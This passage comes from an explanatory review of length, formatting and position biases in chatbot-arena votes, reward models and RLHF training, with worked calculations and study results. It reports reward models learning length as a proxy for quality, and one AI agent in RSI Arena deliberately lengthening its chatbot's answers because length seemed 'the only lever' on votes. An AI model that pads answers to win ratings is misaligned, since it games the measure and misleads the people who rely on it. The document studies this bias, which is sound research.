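Bold text, headers and lists often appear in the same answers, so a regression that includes only one of them attributes some of the others' effect to it. The last column uses slightly fewer votes and limits the influence of extreme answers, but these differences do not explain the fall for bold text. On exactly the same votes, adding length and language to the regression lowers the estimate for bold text from 20.4 to 11.0 per cent.

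Length raises the odds by 8.3 per cent in the full regression, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.7 to 10.6. The estimate falls to 5.0 per cent when the analysis includes only votes on pairs of chatbots that the website chose at random. In Chatbot Arena, length accounted for most of the formatting effect, but in the French data bold text has a separate effect.

The estimate for length also fell substantially when Zilinskas and colleagues added the language measures to the regression, which had previously included only length and the formatting features. One of these measures, the type-token ratio, is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The ratio falls as answers get longer because common words recur. An answer of 50 words might contain 40 different ones, a ratio of 0.8, whereas an answer of 500 words might contain 250, a ratio of 0.5.

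In the full regression, an answer whose type-token ratio is one standard deviation higher has 26.3 per cent lower odds of winning. Short answers have high ratios, so this is probably partly an effect of length. If an answer one standard deviation longer usually had a ratio half a standard deviation lower, the two estimates together would raise its odds by about 26 per cent, giving it a 56 per cent chance of winning. The length estimate of 8.3 per cent applies to an answer that gets longer without repeating more of its words, which few answers do.

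Zilinskas and colleagues also measured word variety within 50-word stretches of each answer. This measure is almost unrelated to length, and an answer one standard deviation higher on it has 16.8 per cent better odds of winning a vote. They caution that the measure may partly reflect technical or specific language, so the result does not show that voters reward a rich vocabulary.

### Short answers and long answers

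The estimated effect of length averages 8.3 per cent, but it is much larger among shorter answers. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the data at the median length, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6 per cent among the shorter answers and by 6.3 per cent among the longer ones. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, that much extra length would give the longer one a 59 per cent chance of winning in the first group and a 52 per cent chance in the second. The median answer had 691 tokens, so many of the "shorter" answers still ran to several paragraphs.

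The contrast may arise partly because the study compares lengths by the difference in tokens. If voters respond instead to the ratio between the two lengths, the same number of extra tokens will seem to matter more when the answers are short.

Voters may also gain more from extra words when an answer is short. Someone who asks how to replace a light switch needs the step about the circuit breaker, and a 40-word answer is more likely to leave it out than a 900-word one. By 900 words, most answers have covered the essentials, and the next 200 words are more likely to be examples or repetition. This fits the experiments, where extra words helped short answers but not answers that were probably already complete.

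The estimate remains positive among the longer answers, so it gives no evidence that voters begin to disfavor length. Because it averages across half the data, it could still miss a reversal among the very longest answers.

### A 72 per cent win rate with an uncertain length effect

Huang and colleagues' RSI Arena had far fewer votes. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors compared the chatbots over four days, online and at a conference on language models in San Francisco. Many of the voters were probably researchers, some of whom would have known about length bias. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the visitor had spent long enough to read both answers. They also included 102 comparisons in which one answer was off topic, and voters got 100 of them right.

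The longer answer won 72 per cent of the 999 votes that named a winner between answers of different lengths. It won 57 per cent when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81 per cent when more than 6.7 times as long. However, the length coefficient in the regression, 0.169, was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The two results differ partly because they are based on different sets of votes. The 72 per cent figure includes comparisons in which both chatbots could search the web. The regression uses only the other 795 votes, counting a tie or a vote for "both are bad" as half a win for each side. A bigger reason is that the regression gives each chatbot a score, and the chatbots that wrote the least were often the weakest.

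For example, half the answers from the lowest-rated chatbot, which DeepSeek's model had trained, were under 473 characters, and a fifth were under 150, about the length of a single sentence. Huang and colleagues also included, for reference, a chatbot that NVIDIA had trained from the same base model. Going by the ratings without style control, NVIDIA's chatbot would win about 90 per cent of votes between the two. Going by the ratings with style control, it would still win about 77 per cent if the answers had the same length and formatting. If it wrote the longer answer every time, the longer answer would therefore win at least 77 per cent of these votes, even if no one cared about length or layout.

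Formatting also helped explain the votes. The coefficients for lists and bold text, 0.294 and 0.223, were both larger than the one for length, but there were too few votes for the regression to separate these effects reliably. Huang and colleagues held a second round of voting after the agents had trained their chatbots further, and the relative sizes of the coefficients changed.

| Feature | First round | Second round |
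|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.223 | −0.007 |
| Sum of all four | 0.679 | 0.726 |

The length coefficient more than doubled, and its interval no longer included zero, while the coefficient for bold text fell to about zero. The sum of the four coefficients hardly changed. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features would beat an otherwise evenly matched rival 66 per cent of the time in the first round and 67 per cent in the second. The votes therefore give better evidence of the combined effect of length and formatting than of either one alone.

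The first round's interval for length, from −0.036 to 0.370, also contains Chatbot Arena's estimate of 0.249. Chance alone could explain the first round's coefficient, but length may still have had an effect, because 795 votes were too few to rule out a fairly large one.

### Annotators and LLM judges on the same answers

Trained annotators also tend to choose the longer answer. In the *PRIMEAPE* data, Mikhailov and colleagues found that annotators favoured it in 60.2 per cent of comparisons, averaged over seven languages and five criteria, with a tie counted as half. For overall quality alone, the figure was 67.8 per cent.

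The average is low partly because annotators declared so many ties. They called 94.6 per cent of the safety comparisons ties, which keeps the longer answer's share near 50 per cent regardless of what they thought of length. That share was 51.0 per cent for safety, 57.2 for truthfulness, 59.4 for naturalness and 65.4 for relevance. The high share for relevance makes sense because annotators had to say which answer better completed the request, and a longer answer has more room to do so.

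The longer answer won on overall quality from 58 per cent of the time in Norwegian and Spanish to 87 per cent in Hindi. The high share in Hindi may come mainly from differences between the chatbots rather than a stronger preference for length among Hindi speakers. In Hindi, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 298 words on average, while the other four chatbots wrote between 120 and 207. GPT-4o-mini was in four of the ten pairs for each question. If it won all four because it was the best at Hindi, and the other six pairs split evenly, the longer answer would win 70 per cent of the time. The remaining 17 percentage points could come from differences among the other four chatbots, a real preference for length, or the tastes of a small team.

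Mikhailov and colleagues also gave the same comparisons to twelve LLM judges, which favoured the longer answer 64.9 per cent of the time, 4.7 percentage points more often than people did. For overall quality, the LLM judges and people chose the longer answer about equally often when the lengths were within 25 per cent of each other. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the LLM judges chose the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

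People and judges compared the same answers, so a difference in the answers' quality can't explain the gap. The judges must have given more weight to length or to something that comes with it, such as detail. But the comparison does not show how much weight either group should have given it.

### Two explanations for the same votes

Longer answers can win because their length sways voters, because good answers tend to be longer, or both. The two explanations lead to different predictions, as the table shows.

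| Test | If length sways voters | If better answers run longer |
|---|---|---|
| Add padding to a complete answer | It wins more votes | It wins no more votes |
| Ask which of two equally accurate answers is more accurate | Raters favour the longer one | Raters favour neither |
| Compare answers of equal quality but different length | The longer one wins more often | They win equally often |
| Remove the effect of length from a ranking | It agrees better with outside tests of ability | It agrees less well |

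Ordinary votes can't be used to measure the effect of padding, because nobody knows which words in each answer are padding. Experiments that tested it gave mixed results. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters preferred the shorter of two rewritten answers, while Wu and Aji's raters judged longer answers more accurate even though neither the long nor the short ones contained errors. The prediction about rankings has not settled the question, since Zilinskas and colleagues found no clear difference in how well the raw and adjusted French rankings matched outside tests.

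Some patterns fit both explanations, even though they seem to favour one. In RSI Arena, the longer answer's share of wins rose with the gap in length. Voters who equate length with effort would produce this pattern, but so would careful voters, because an answer one-seventh as long as its rival has probably left something out. Extra length may matter most among short French answers because it fills real gaps in them, or because the same number of extra words is easier to notice in a short answer.

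The ratings in RSI Arena give slightly more support to the view that better answers run longer. Chatbots that wrote longer answers had higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation was still 0.72 after Huang and colleagues adjusted the ratings for length and formatting. If these chatbots had won votes only because their answers were longer, a full adjustment should have removed most of the correlation. But the adjustment may have been too small, because it relied on an uncertain estimate of the length effect, and there were only ten chatbots.

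Visitors to the French arena who exchange several messages with both chatbots before voting can judge more than the look of one answer. In the full regression, the effect of bold text fell from 15.8 per cent after a single question to 3.1 per cent after several. The effect of length fell only from 10.9 to 7.7 per cent, a change that chance could explain. If voters used length as a quick sign of quality, we might expect its effect to fade as that of bold text did. Its persistence suggests that longer answers contain some information that voters still want. However, visitors chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed in their questions or in how closely they read.

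### Differences between answers from the same chatbot

Giving each chatbot its own score prevents the regression from attributing all of a strong chatbot's advantage to length when that chatbot also writes long answers. In the French data, including these scores greatly changed the estimated effects of several other features. When Zilinskas and colleagues left the scores out, bold text raised the odds of winning by 29.1 per cent and longer sentences raised them by 23.7 per cent. With the scores included, these figures fell to 11.0 and 2.3 per cent.

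A chatbot's overall score doesn't measure how well it answered a particular question. Suppose two equally good chatbots each refuse to answer one question in 20, never the same one. In 100 comparisons, ten will pair a one-sentence refusal with a full answer. If voters always choose the full answer in those ten, and the longer answer wins half of the other 90, the longer answer will win 55 overall. The regression will show a length effect even though no voter cared about length. Controlling for the chatbots' scores can't remove this effect, because their scores are equal.

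Topics can create the same problem. A chatbot may be better at mathematics than at history and also write longer answers in mathematics, where it works through each step. Its score reflects its average strength across both subjects, so it will win more often in mathematics than the score predicts. The regression may attribute those extra wins to the longer answers.

Including the scores can also hide a real bias. If a chatbot adds the same 100 words of padding to every answer and voters reward the padding, the regression may count the extra wins as ability. It can correct for this only by estimating the effect of length from other differences in length, and voters may value the extra words in those cases more or less than the padding.

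An experiment could avoid these problems. In 2024, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials on length and formatting, and in 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues called for similar experiments on presentation. Formatting is easier to test than length, because an arena can remove bolding from randomly chosen answers without changing a word. Shortening an answer means cutting words, and someone would have to decide whether the reader needed them.

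## How the biases pass into reward models and chatbots

A reward model learns from raters' choices, so it can also learn their biases. If raters see the answers in random order, most of the position bias averages out in the training data. A preference for length remains, because length is part of the answer itself. Training a chatbot against the reward model can then turn a slight preference for length into much longer answers.

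### Position bias under random order

If the better answer's true score is 1 point higher, raters with no position bias would choose it σ(1), or 73.1 per cent, of the time. If the first answer shown gets a bonus of 0.2, it would win 55 per cent of comparisons between equally good answers, a larger effect than the studies of human raters suggest. With this bonus, the better answer wins σ(1.2), or 76.9 per cent, of the time when it comes first and σ(0.8), or 69.0 per cent, when it comes second. If both orders are equally common, it wins 72.9 per cent of the time overall.

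A scalar reward model scores answers one at a time, without information about their order, so it can at best fit this average. A win rate of 72.9 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 0.99, which is almost the true gap. The bonus doesn't cancel exactly because σ flattens towards the top, so adding 0.2 to the gap raises the win rate by 3.7 points, while subtracting 0.2 lowers it by 4.1. A much larger bonus of 1, enough for the first answer to win 73 per cent of comparisons between equally good answers, would shrink the learned gap to 0.80, but the reward model would still score the better answer higher.

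The position bonus cancels out only across many pairs. If raters see a pair in only one order, their votes on it include the full bonus. The reward model averages this out only because it is also trained on similar answers in the opposite position. With few training pairs, some of the bias will remain as noise.

If the order of answers is not randomised, a chatbot whose answers always come in the favoured position gains the whole bonus of 0.2. The reward model is not given the position, but it can pick up whatever distinguishes that chatbot's answers, such as phrasing or layout, and it will credit the 0.2 to those features. This could have happened with HelpSteer2-Preference if, as its creators suggested, stronger chatbots wrote more of the second answers. If longer answers came second more often, a reward model would learn the position bias as a preference for length.

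A pairwise evaluator reads both answers together, so it can learn the position effect directly if its training pairs keep the order that raters saw. Shuffling the answers within each pair before training removes that signal, but training can still produce an order bias that no rater had.

### Why length stays with the answer

Suppose that raters choose according to each answer's quality, q, plus a bonus of g for each standard deviation of length, z. The probability that they choose A is then:

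P(A preferred) = σ((q_A + g × z_A) − (q_B + g × z_B))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with q + g × z in place of each answer's score. A reward model trained on these choices will therefore learn q + g × z, if it has enough data and can recognise both parts. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove the length bias, because each answer keeps its length. Collecting more votes doesn't remove it either, and only lets the reward model estimate g more precisely.

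In the light-switch example, raters may value the warning about the circuit breaker but not the repeated instructions. A good reward model could learn the same preference, but it would need enough examples of both useful and repetitive additions, and length is much easier to detect than usefulness. A reward model could therefore learn to favour length in general, even from raters who only wanted complete answers.

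### How training enlarges a small preference

As with InstructGPT, developers usually penalise a chatbot for drifting too far from the starting model. The training maximises the average reward minus b times a measure of how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A large b keeps the chatbot close to the original, and a small b lets it change more. The probabilities that maximise this quantity are:

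new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / b)

If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, the higher-scoring answer becomes exp(1), or about 2.7, times as likely as the other when b = 0.1, and about 7.4 times as likely when b = 0.05. Raters whose preferences followed the same scores would have chosen it only 52.5 per cent of the time.

The same formula gives the change in length. Suppose the original chatbot's answer lengths follow a normal distribution, and z is the number of standard deviations by which an answer is longer than average. Suppose also that the reward rises by 0.08 for each standard deviation and that the rest of the reward is independent of length. The new distribution of lengths is:

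exp(−z² / 2) × exp(0.08 × z / b) ∝ exp(−(z − 0.08 / b)² / 2)

The right-hand side is the original bell curve shifted right by 0.08 / b standard deviations. The average answer therefore becomes 0.8 standard deviations longer at b = 0.1 and 1.6 longer at b = 0.05. If the original answers averaged 200 words with a standard deviation of 80, the new averages would be 264 and 328 words.

With a slope of 0.08, the longer of two answers that differ by one standard deviation in length and in nothing else has only a 52 per cent chance of winning. Yet at b = 0.05, about 95 per cent of the trained chatbot's answers would be longer than the original average. A rater who slightly favours length still often chooses the shorter answer, but training consistently shifts probability from shorter answers to longer ones.

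The result depends on several assumptions. Real answer lengths often have a long tail, with a few answers far longer than the rest. The average length would then grow more, perhaps up to the maximum the developer allows. If the reward levels off as answers get longer, the average would grow less. Training may also stop before the chatbot reaches the best balance between reward and penalty.

The assumption of independence matters most when judging whether growth in length is a fault. Useful answers are often longer, so a chatbot that learns to be more useful will also write more. Suppose that one standard deviation of usefulness raises the reward by 0.5 and that usefulness has a correlation of 0.2 with length. At b = 0.1, usefulness alone would make the average answer longer by 1.0 standard deviation (0.5 × 0.2 / 0.1). The direct bonus for length would add another 0.8, and nobody could tell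 from the total of 1.8 alone how much of the growth was padding.

### How much of the reward gain came from length in 2023

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this growth in models that were small for the time. They trained a reward model on each of three datasets, then used reinforcement learning to raise the rewards it gave to versions of Llama-7B that already followed instructions. Only WebGPT, which has 19,600 pairs of answers to general questions, contains people's direct comparisons of model answers. Stack uses upvotes on technical questions instead. For RLCD, a language model was told to write one helpful answer and one unhelpful one, so no person chose between them.

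Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward came from length by grouping answers into 20-token ranges of length and comparing the average reward in each group before and after training. Suppose that before training almost all answers were 100 tokens long and scored 0 on average, while the few 200-token answers averaged 1. If training makes every answer 200 tokens long and raises the average score to 1.05, the reward has risen by about 1.05, but only 0.05 of that is an improvement among answers of the same length.

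They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored each answer by how close it came to a target length. To judge the results, they used 12 simulated annotators (OpenAI models with different instructions) on 500 prompts per dataset. The win rates below are against the model before reinforcement learning.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
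| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within groups of similar length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate after training with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight original answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Only 2.0 per cent came from higher reward among answers of similar length, but this figure is uncertain because the answers before and after training differed so much in length that few length groups contained both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on a model trained with a penalty three times as large, whose answers stayed shorter. The share of the gain within length groups was then 15.1 per cent. On Stack, where answers were already close to the length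 limit, more than half of the gain came from something other than length. Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length may be legitimate when longer answers contain more information.

Training with a formula that scored answers only by length, ignoring what they said, worked about as well as training with reward models that had learned from tens of thousands of comparisons. With 500 prompts, the margin of error on each win rate is more than four percentage points, so the differences of one or two points between the two methods could be due to chance.

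But length alone doesn't explain the judges' choices. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent of comparisons. The model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent, so its training must have changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the original model discouraged repetitive filler, so the model reached the target length by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the same formula produced answers of 167 tokens that won only 53 per cent. Since all the judges were language models, the results don't show whether people would have liked the longer answers as much.

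The larger penalty also allows a rough check of the formula for growth in length. Under the formula, tripling the penalty should cut growth to a third. On WebGPT, growth fell by even more, from 130 tokens to 20. But it barely changed on Stack (54 tokens to 47) or RLCD (35 to 38). The limit on length could explain the result for Stack, but not the one for RLCD. The formula therefore helps explain why small preferences can grow, but it cannot reliably forecast growth in length for a particular chatbot.

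### From a slight lean in the votes to a strong one in the scores

On WebGPT, raters chose the longer answer in only 55.7 per cent of pairs. Yet when the model wrote eight answers to the same question, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward averaged 0.72. For Stack and RLCD, the longer answer was preferred in 59.6 and 63.1 per cent of pairs, and the correlations were 0.55 and 0.67.

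A weak preference for longer answers among raters can lead to a strong correlation between length and a reward model's scores. Raters chose the longer answer in 55.7 per cent of pairs, but their votes also depended on accuracy, clarity, personal taste and chance. The reward model's scores reflect only what it learned from those votes. If it learns the effect of length but misses most of the others, length will account for much of the variation in its scores. The WebGPT reward model agreed with raters on 61.5 per cent of pairs, only about six percentage points more than it would have by always choosing the longer answer.

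Singhal and colleagues looked for the source of the reward model's preference for longer answers by tracking its confidence in each training pair, meaning how much higher it scored the answer that raters had chosen. For most pairs the difference stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. Raters had mostly chosen the longer answer in the pairs it got confidently right, and usually the shorter one in the pairs it got confidently wrong. The model seems to have learned from a small set of easy pairs that longer answers are better, then applied this rule to pairs where it did not hold.

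Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* that, in 14 public datasets used to train reward models, the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. They concluded that the length bias in chatbots comes from people's preference for longer answers.

The 14 datasets are weaker evidence about people than this suggests, because people did not make all the choices and the datasets are not independent. In one dataset, answers written by GPT-4 replaced the ones that people had chosen. In another, a reward model made the choices. Two of the datasets are versions of the same collection, UltraFeedback, and at least one combines several existing datasets. The pattern is still clearly common in the data that developers use.

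Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer the same questions normally, with an instruction to give only the most crucial points, and with an instruction to cover all relevant aspects thoroughly. They then scored the answers with ten reward models. All ten gave the concise answers the lowest average score and the detailed answers the highest. Averaged over the ten models, the scores were 1.16 for concise answers, 3.23 for ordinary ones and 4.09 for detailed ones.

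In nine of the ten, scores rose more from concise to ordinary answers than from ordinary to detailed ones. This resembles the French arena, where extra length helped short answers most. Some of the difference in scores is probably justified, because an answer limited to the crucial points leaves things out. Hu and colleagues also made answers longer without adding information, by repeating the same text three times, but they used these to test LLM judges and report no reward-model scores for them. GPT-4 as a judge preferred the single copy. The edited pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, where reward models favoured lengthened answers that people disliked, are a better test of padding.

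### Tests of newer reward models

Newer reward models still tend to give longer answers higher scores, but the link looks weaker than in 2023. *PIKA* (2025) tested one on 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The answers it chose were on average 7.5 per cent longer than those it rejected (about 5,340 characters against 4,970). It chose the longest of the five for 30.8 per cent of prompts, compared with the 20 per cent expected if its choices were unrelated to length. The correlation between length and reward was 0.31, and *PIKA* concludes that length was not the dominant factor.

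A reward model whose scores correlate only mildly with length can lengthen a chatbot's answers a lot when a developer trains against it, even if it has little effect when used to choose among a few answers. Under the assumptions of the earlier derivation, training increases average length, in standard deviations, by the correlation between length and reward times the standard deviation of the reward, divided by b. With a correlation of 0.31, a reward standard deviation of 0.5 and b = 0.1, answers would grow by about 1.6 standard deviations. Picking the highest-scoring of five answers, as in *PIKA*, would make them only about 0.36 standard deviations longer.

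*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured the rank correlation between answer length and reward on RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models. The correlation was 0.37 for a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and 0.27 for one from Skywork. Skywork had trained its model to have no length bias. The positive correlation does not prove that this training failed, since the better answers in the test set may also have been longer.

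The study also reports that some newer reward models overcorrect for length bias by penalising long answers too much. This can happen even if length and reward are positively correlated overall. Suppose that complete answers are usually longer than incomplete ones and should score 1 point more. A reward model that deducts 0.4 points for their length will undervalue them but still score them higher on average, so its rewards will correlate positively with length. It might also prefer a short answer with a small omission to a long one with none.

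For a harder test, *BiasReducer* (2026) collected 1,000 pairs of answers from a public release of arena votes, choosing pairs where the voter preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer. It uses the original answers unedited, so they reflect what people see in an arena. A reward model that relies on length will do badly on them.

A reward model could also do badly on this test without exaggerating voters' preferences. If six voters in ten would choose the longer of two answers, a model that predicts voters perfectly should give that answer the higher score. But the test includes the pair only if the voter was one of the four who prefer the shorter answer, so the model gets it wrong. To find out whether a reward model exaggerates voters' preferences, researchers would also have to test it on pairs in which the voter chose the longer answer, and compare the error rates.

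Answers can also grow longer for reasons other than human choices. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which the reward came from a list of criteria instead of a model of people's preferences. Criteria that were met by including something, such as a particular fact, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Among answers to the same prompt, longer ones met more of these criteria but did no better on the criteria that were met by leaving something out. A checklist of desirable contents therefore rewards length even if none of its writers like long answers. Human raters who look for specific points may produce the same pattern.

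### An evaluator that preferred the first reply

A pairwise evaluator can learn an order bias that its test does not reveal. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained a small evaluator to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. Its input was the internal activity of a language model called Ouro as Ouro processed each reply, rather than the text itself. The preferences came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose between two replies in a conversation. An early version of the paper reported 95.2 per cent accuracy, a figure Kirin later withdrew.

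The order of the two replies was random during training, but during testing the reply that the person had preferred always came first. An evaluator that always chose the first reply would therefore have scored 100 per cent. When Kirin repeated the test on 8,552 pairs, accuracy was 94.9 per cent in the original order and 19.2 per cent with the replies swapped. In 75.8 per cent of pairs, the evaluator chose the first reply both times.

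| Result over both orders | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Chose the first reply both times | 75.8% |
| Chose the second reply both times | 0.1% |
| Chose the reply that people preferred both times | 19.1% |
| Chose the other reply both times | 5.0% |

The evaluator had learned something about the replies, but the effect of order usually drowned it out. Kirin separated the two by writing s(A, B) for the evaluator's score when A comes first, where a positive score means that it prefers A:

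content = (s(A, B) − s(B, A)) / 2

order = (s(A, B) + s(B, A)) / 2

The order part averaged +1.26. If the content part favours A by 0.5, for example, A scores 1.76 when it comes first. When B comes first, B scores 1.26 − 0.5 = 0.76, which is still positive, so the evaluator prefers B. Judging each pair by the content part alone, which is equivalent to averaging over both orders, gave an accuracy of 64.7 per cent.

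Kirin checked the first version for an order effect by scoring 100 pairs in both orders. The scores in the two orders had a correlation of −0.94, so a high score in one usually went with a low score in the other, as expected if the evaluator responds to the content. But adding 1.26 to every score doesn't change a correlation, so a check that could detect the evaluator's response to the difference between the replies could not detect the large bonus it also gave to the first one.

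The fixed order also led Kirin to report the wrong stage of training. The evaluator went through the training data five times, and the table shows its accuracy after the first, second and last passes. The fixed-order figures come from the first version of the paper.

| | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply always first | 83.3% | 95.2% | 62.4% |
| Averaged over both orders | 63.7% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

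The evaluator's ability to judge the replies improved slightly, while its preference for the first reply peaked after the second pass and had disappeared by the fourth. Its score on the fixed-order test followed that preference, peaking after the second pass and then falling sharply. Kirin had originally credited the peak in the score to a well-timed training schedule.

Raters' position bias is unlikely to have caused the evaluator's preference, because the order in training was random, regardless of where the replies had appeared on a rater's screen. The evaluator developed the preference during training and later lost it. The case is evidence that order can distort a pairwise evaluator, so researchers need to test one in both orders. It is not evidence that raters passed on a bias.

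A scalar reward model scores each reply separately, so it cannot have position bias, and it may be only slightly less accurate than a model that reads both replies together. Kirin also trained two other small networks on the same kind of data. The one that read both replies together was right in 65.6 per cent of pairs, and the one that scored each reply separately was right in 64.9 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 1.4 percentage points. These results come from one family of language models and one dataset, and larger evaluators might gain more from reading both replies.

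### Chatbots retrained on arena votes

RSI Arena is a rare study of developers training on votes from their own chatbot's users, although here the developers were AI agents. After the first round of voting, Huang and colleagues gave each of the ten agents the votes on its own chatbot, which covered between 213 and 276 comparisons and included both answers and the verdict for each. They did not tell the agents what the votes showed, so the agents had to find any patterns themselves, including the success of longer answers. The agents had three more days of training, and the new chatbots then competed in a second arena.

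The chatbot that DeepSeek's model had trained changed most between the two rounds. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. In ratings that control for length and formatting, it went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's chatbot, which was the same in both rounds, to 35 points behind. Its expected share of wins against NVIDIA's chatbot, with length and formatting equal, therefore rose from 23 to 45 per cent.

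Without style control, it narrowed the gap by 305 points, from 386 to 81. The comparison suggests that length and formatting account for a little under half of the improvement and that something else accounts for the rest. This split is approximate because Huang and colleagues estimated the effects of style separately in each round.

The extra length probably improved the answers as well as pleasing voters who like long ones. Huang and colleagues report that the agents responded to problems such as incomplete answers and unnecessary refusals. On WildBench, where an LLM judge rates answers to real users' questions, the chatbot's score rose from −27.2 to −17.3. Its typical progress on 12 benchmarks of specific skills rose by only 4 points on a scale where 100 means matching NVIDIA's chatbot. The WildBench result is consistent with better ordinary answers, though an LLM judge may also favour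 length. The 12 benchmarks mostly test skills that a fuller answer would not help.

The DeepSeek agent trained its chatbot with supervised fine-tuning, in which a chatbot learns to imitate example answers, rather than against a reward model. The examples were a broad mix of public data and the winning answers from its own comparisons, which it repeated 60 times. It also tuned the chatbot's standing instructions and how it chose its words.

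Training a chatbot to imitate winning answers can make its answers longer, even without a reward model. Suppose every comparison is between a 200-word answer and a 400-word one, and the longer one wins 72 per cent of the time, as it did in the first round. The winners then average 344 words, compared with 300 for all answers. A chatbot that learns to imitate the winners will write more, whether they won because they were longer or because they were better. The increase can be far larger for a chatbot that writes much less than its rivals, because most of the answers that beat it are long.

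The other agents used their votes in different ways, and not all of their chatbots became wordier. The last column gives each chatbot's style-controlled rating minus that of NVIDIA's chatbot, before and after the second round of training.

| Agent's model | Use of the votes in training | Median answer (tokens) | Rating relative to NVIDIA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Imitated preferred answers | 61 → 508 | −207 → −35 |
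| Step 5 Preview | Imitated preferred answers | 326 → 322 | −160 → −62 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | None | 342 → 460 | −92 → −24 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Imitated preferred answers | 269 → 375 | −156 → −96 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Learned from preferred and rejected pairs | 358 → 382 | −113 → −68 |
| Grok 4.7 | Learned from preferred and rejected pairs | 454 → 401 | −56 → −46 |
| GLM-5.3 | Imitated preferred answers | 523 → 414 | −70 → −61 |
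| GPT-6 Astra | Rewrote answers and imitated those | 519 → 305 | +1 → +7 |
| Kimi K3 | Learned from preferred and rejected pairs | 394 → 468 | −112 → −125 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Learned from preferred and rejected pairs | 335 → 322 | −69 → −83 |

Five of the ten chatbots wrote longer answers and five wrote shorter ones. The Astra-trained chatbot cut its median answer length by two-fifths and kept its rank, while the Kimi-trained one wrote more and dropped in the ranking. Across all ten, the rank correlation between the relative change in length and the change in rating is 0.6. Huang and colleagues note that with only ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

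The GLM-trained chatbot shows how training on votes can shorten answers. It learned from the answers people preferred in its comparisons, including its opponents' answers. Its median answer had been the longest of any agent's chatbot, so many of those opponents' answers were probably shorter. The effect of training on votes depends both on what voters like and on how a chatbot's answers compare with the ones that beat them.

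Huang and colleagues caution that the comparison between rounds does not isolate the effect of human feedback. The agents also had more time and computing power, and the second arena had different questions and possibly different voters. The MiniMax-trained chatbot gained 68 points without training on the votes. Each agent trained its chatbot only once, so some of the differences could be luck. The improvement under style control also does not prove that the new answers were better in ways unrelated to length, because the adjustment may not remove the full effect of going from 61 tokens to 508.

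The agents' records give more direct evidence that at least one of them tried to make its chatbot's answers longer. That agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed both the chatbot's instructions and its training answers to encourage longer replies. Another agent did use a reward model, but only to choose between instructions and between saved versions of its chatbot. By that agent's measurement, the reward model matched people's votes about as well as answer length did.

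## Corrections that have been tested

Developers can correct for bias when they collect raters' choices, train a reward model or publish a ranking. Position bias is easier to correct than length bias at every stage, because swapping two answers does not change their quality. Corrections for length make chatbots write less, but it is much harder to show that the words they cut were padding.

### Random order, flipped copies and instructions

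Randomising the order of answers is enough to protect a scalar reward model from position bias, but a pairwise evaluator can still learn to favour one position. Wang and colleagues therefore added a copy of each training pair with the answers swapped and the verdict changed to match. The second answer had won 53.3 per cent of the original pairs. With the copies included, each position wins exactly half, so favouring either one does not help the evaluator predict the verdict.

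They tried this on an evaluator that writes a comparison of the two answers and then names the better one. The table shows its scores on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 test comparisons.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With flipped copies | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Without flipped copies | 86.8 | 95.8 | 76.1 | 89.5 | 86.0 |

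Nearly all of the overall gain comes from Chat-Hard, which pairs a good answer with a great one. Position should matter most in such close pairs, so the gain is consistent with reduced position bias. But two of the four scores fell slightly, and the copies doubled the number of training examples, which may have helped for other reasons. The scores are only indirect evidence about position bias because they measure accuracy, not how often the evaluator changed its choice after a swap. Wang and colleagues' scalar reward models, which cannot have a position bias, scored between 91.5 and 94.1.

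Collecting several judgements of each pair reduces random errors but not errors that raters share. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the pairs on which raters still disagreed or showed no overall preference. This raised a measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. But if all of a pair's raters favour padded answers, they will agree, and the pair will stay in the data.

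Researchers who told raters to disregard length, which seems the most direct correction, did not test whether the instruction worked. Wang and colleagues told their raters to penalise unnecessary words. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, had eight college students compare answers under a guideline that listed efficiency and brevity among the criteria. Neither team had a comparison group without the instruction, so their results cannot show whether it changed anyone's choices.

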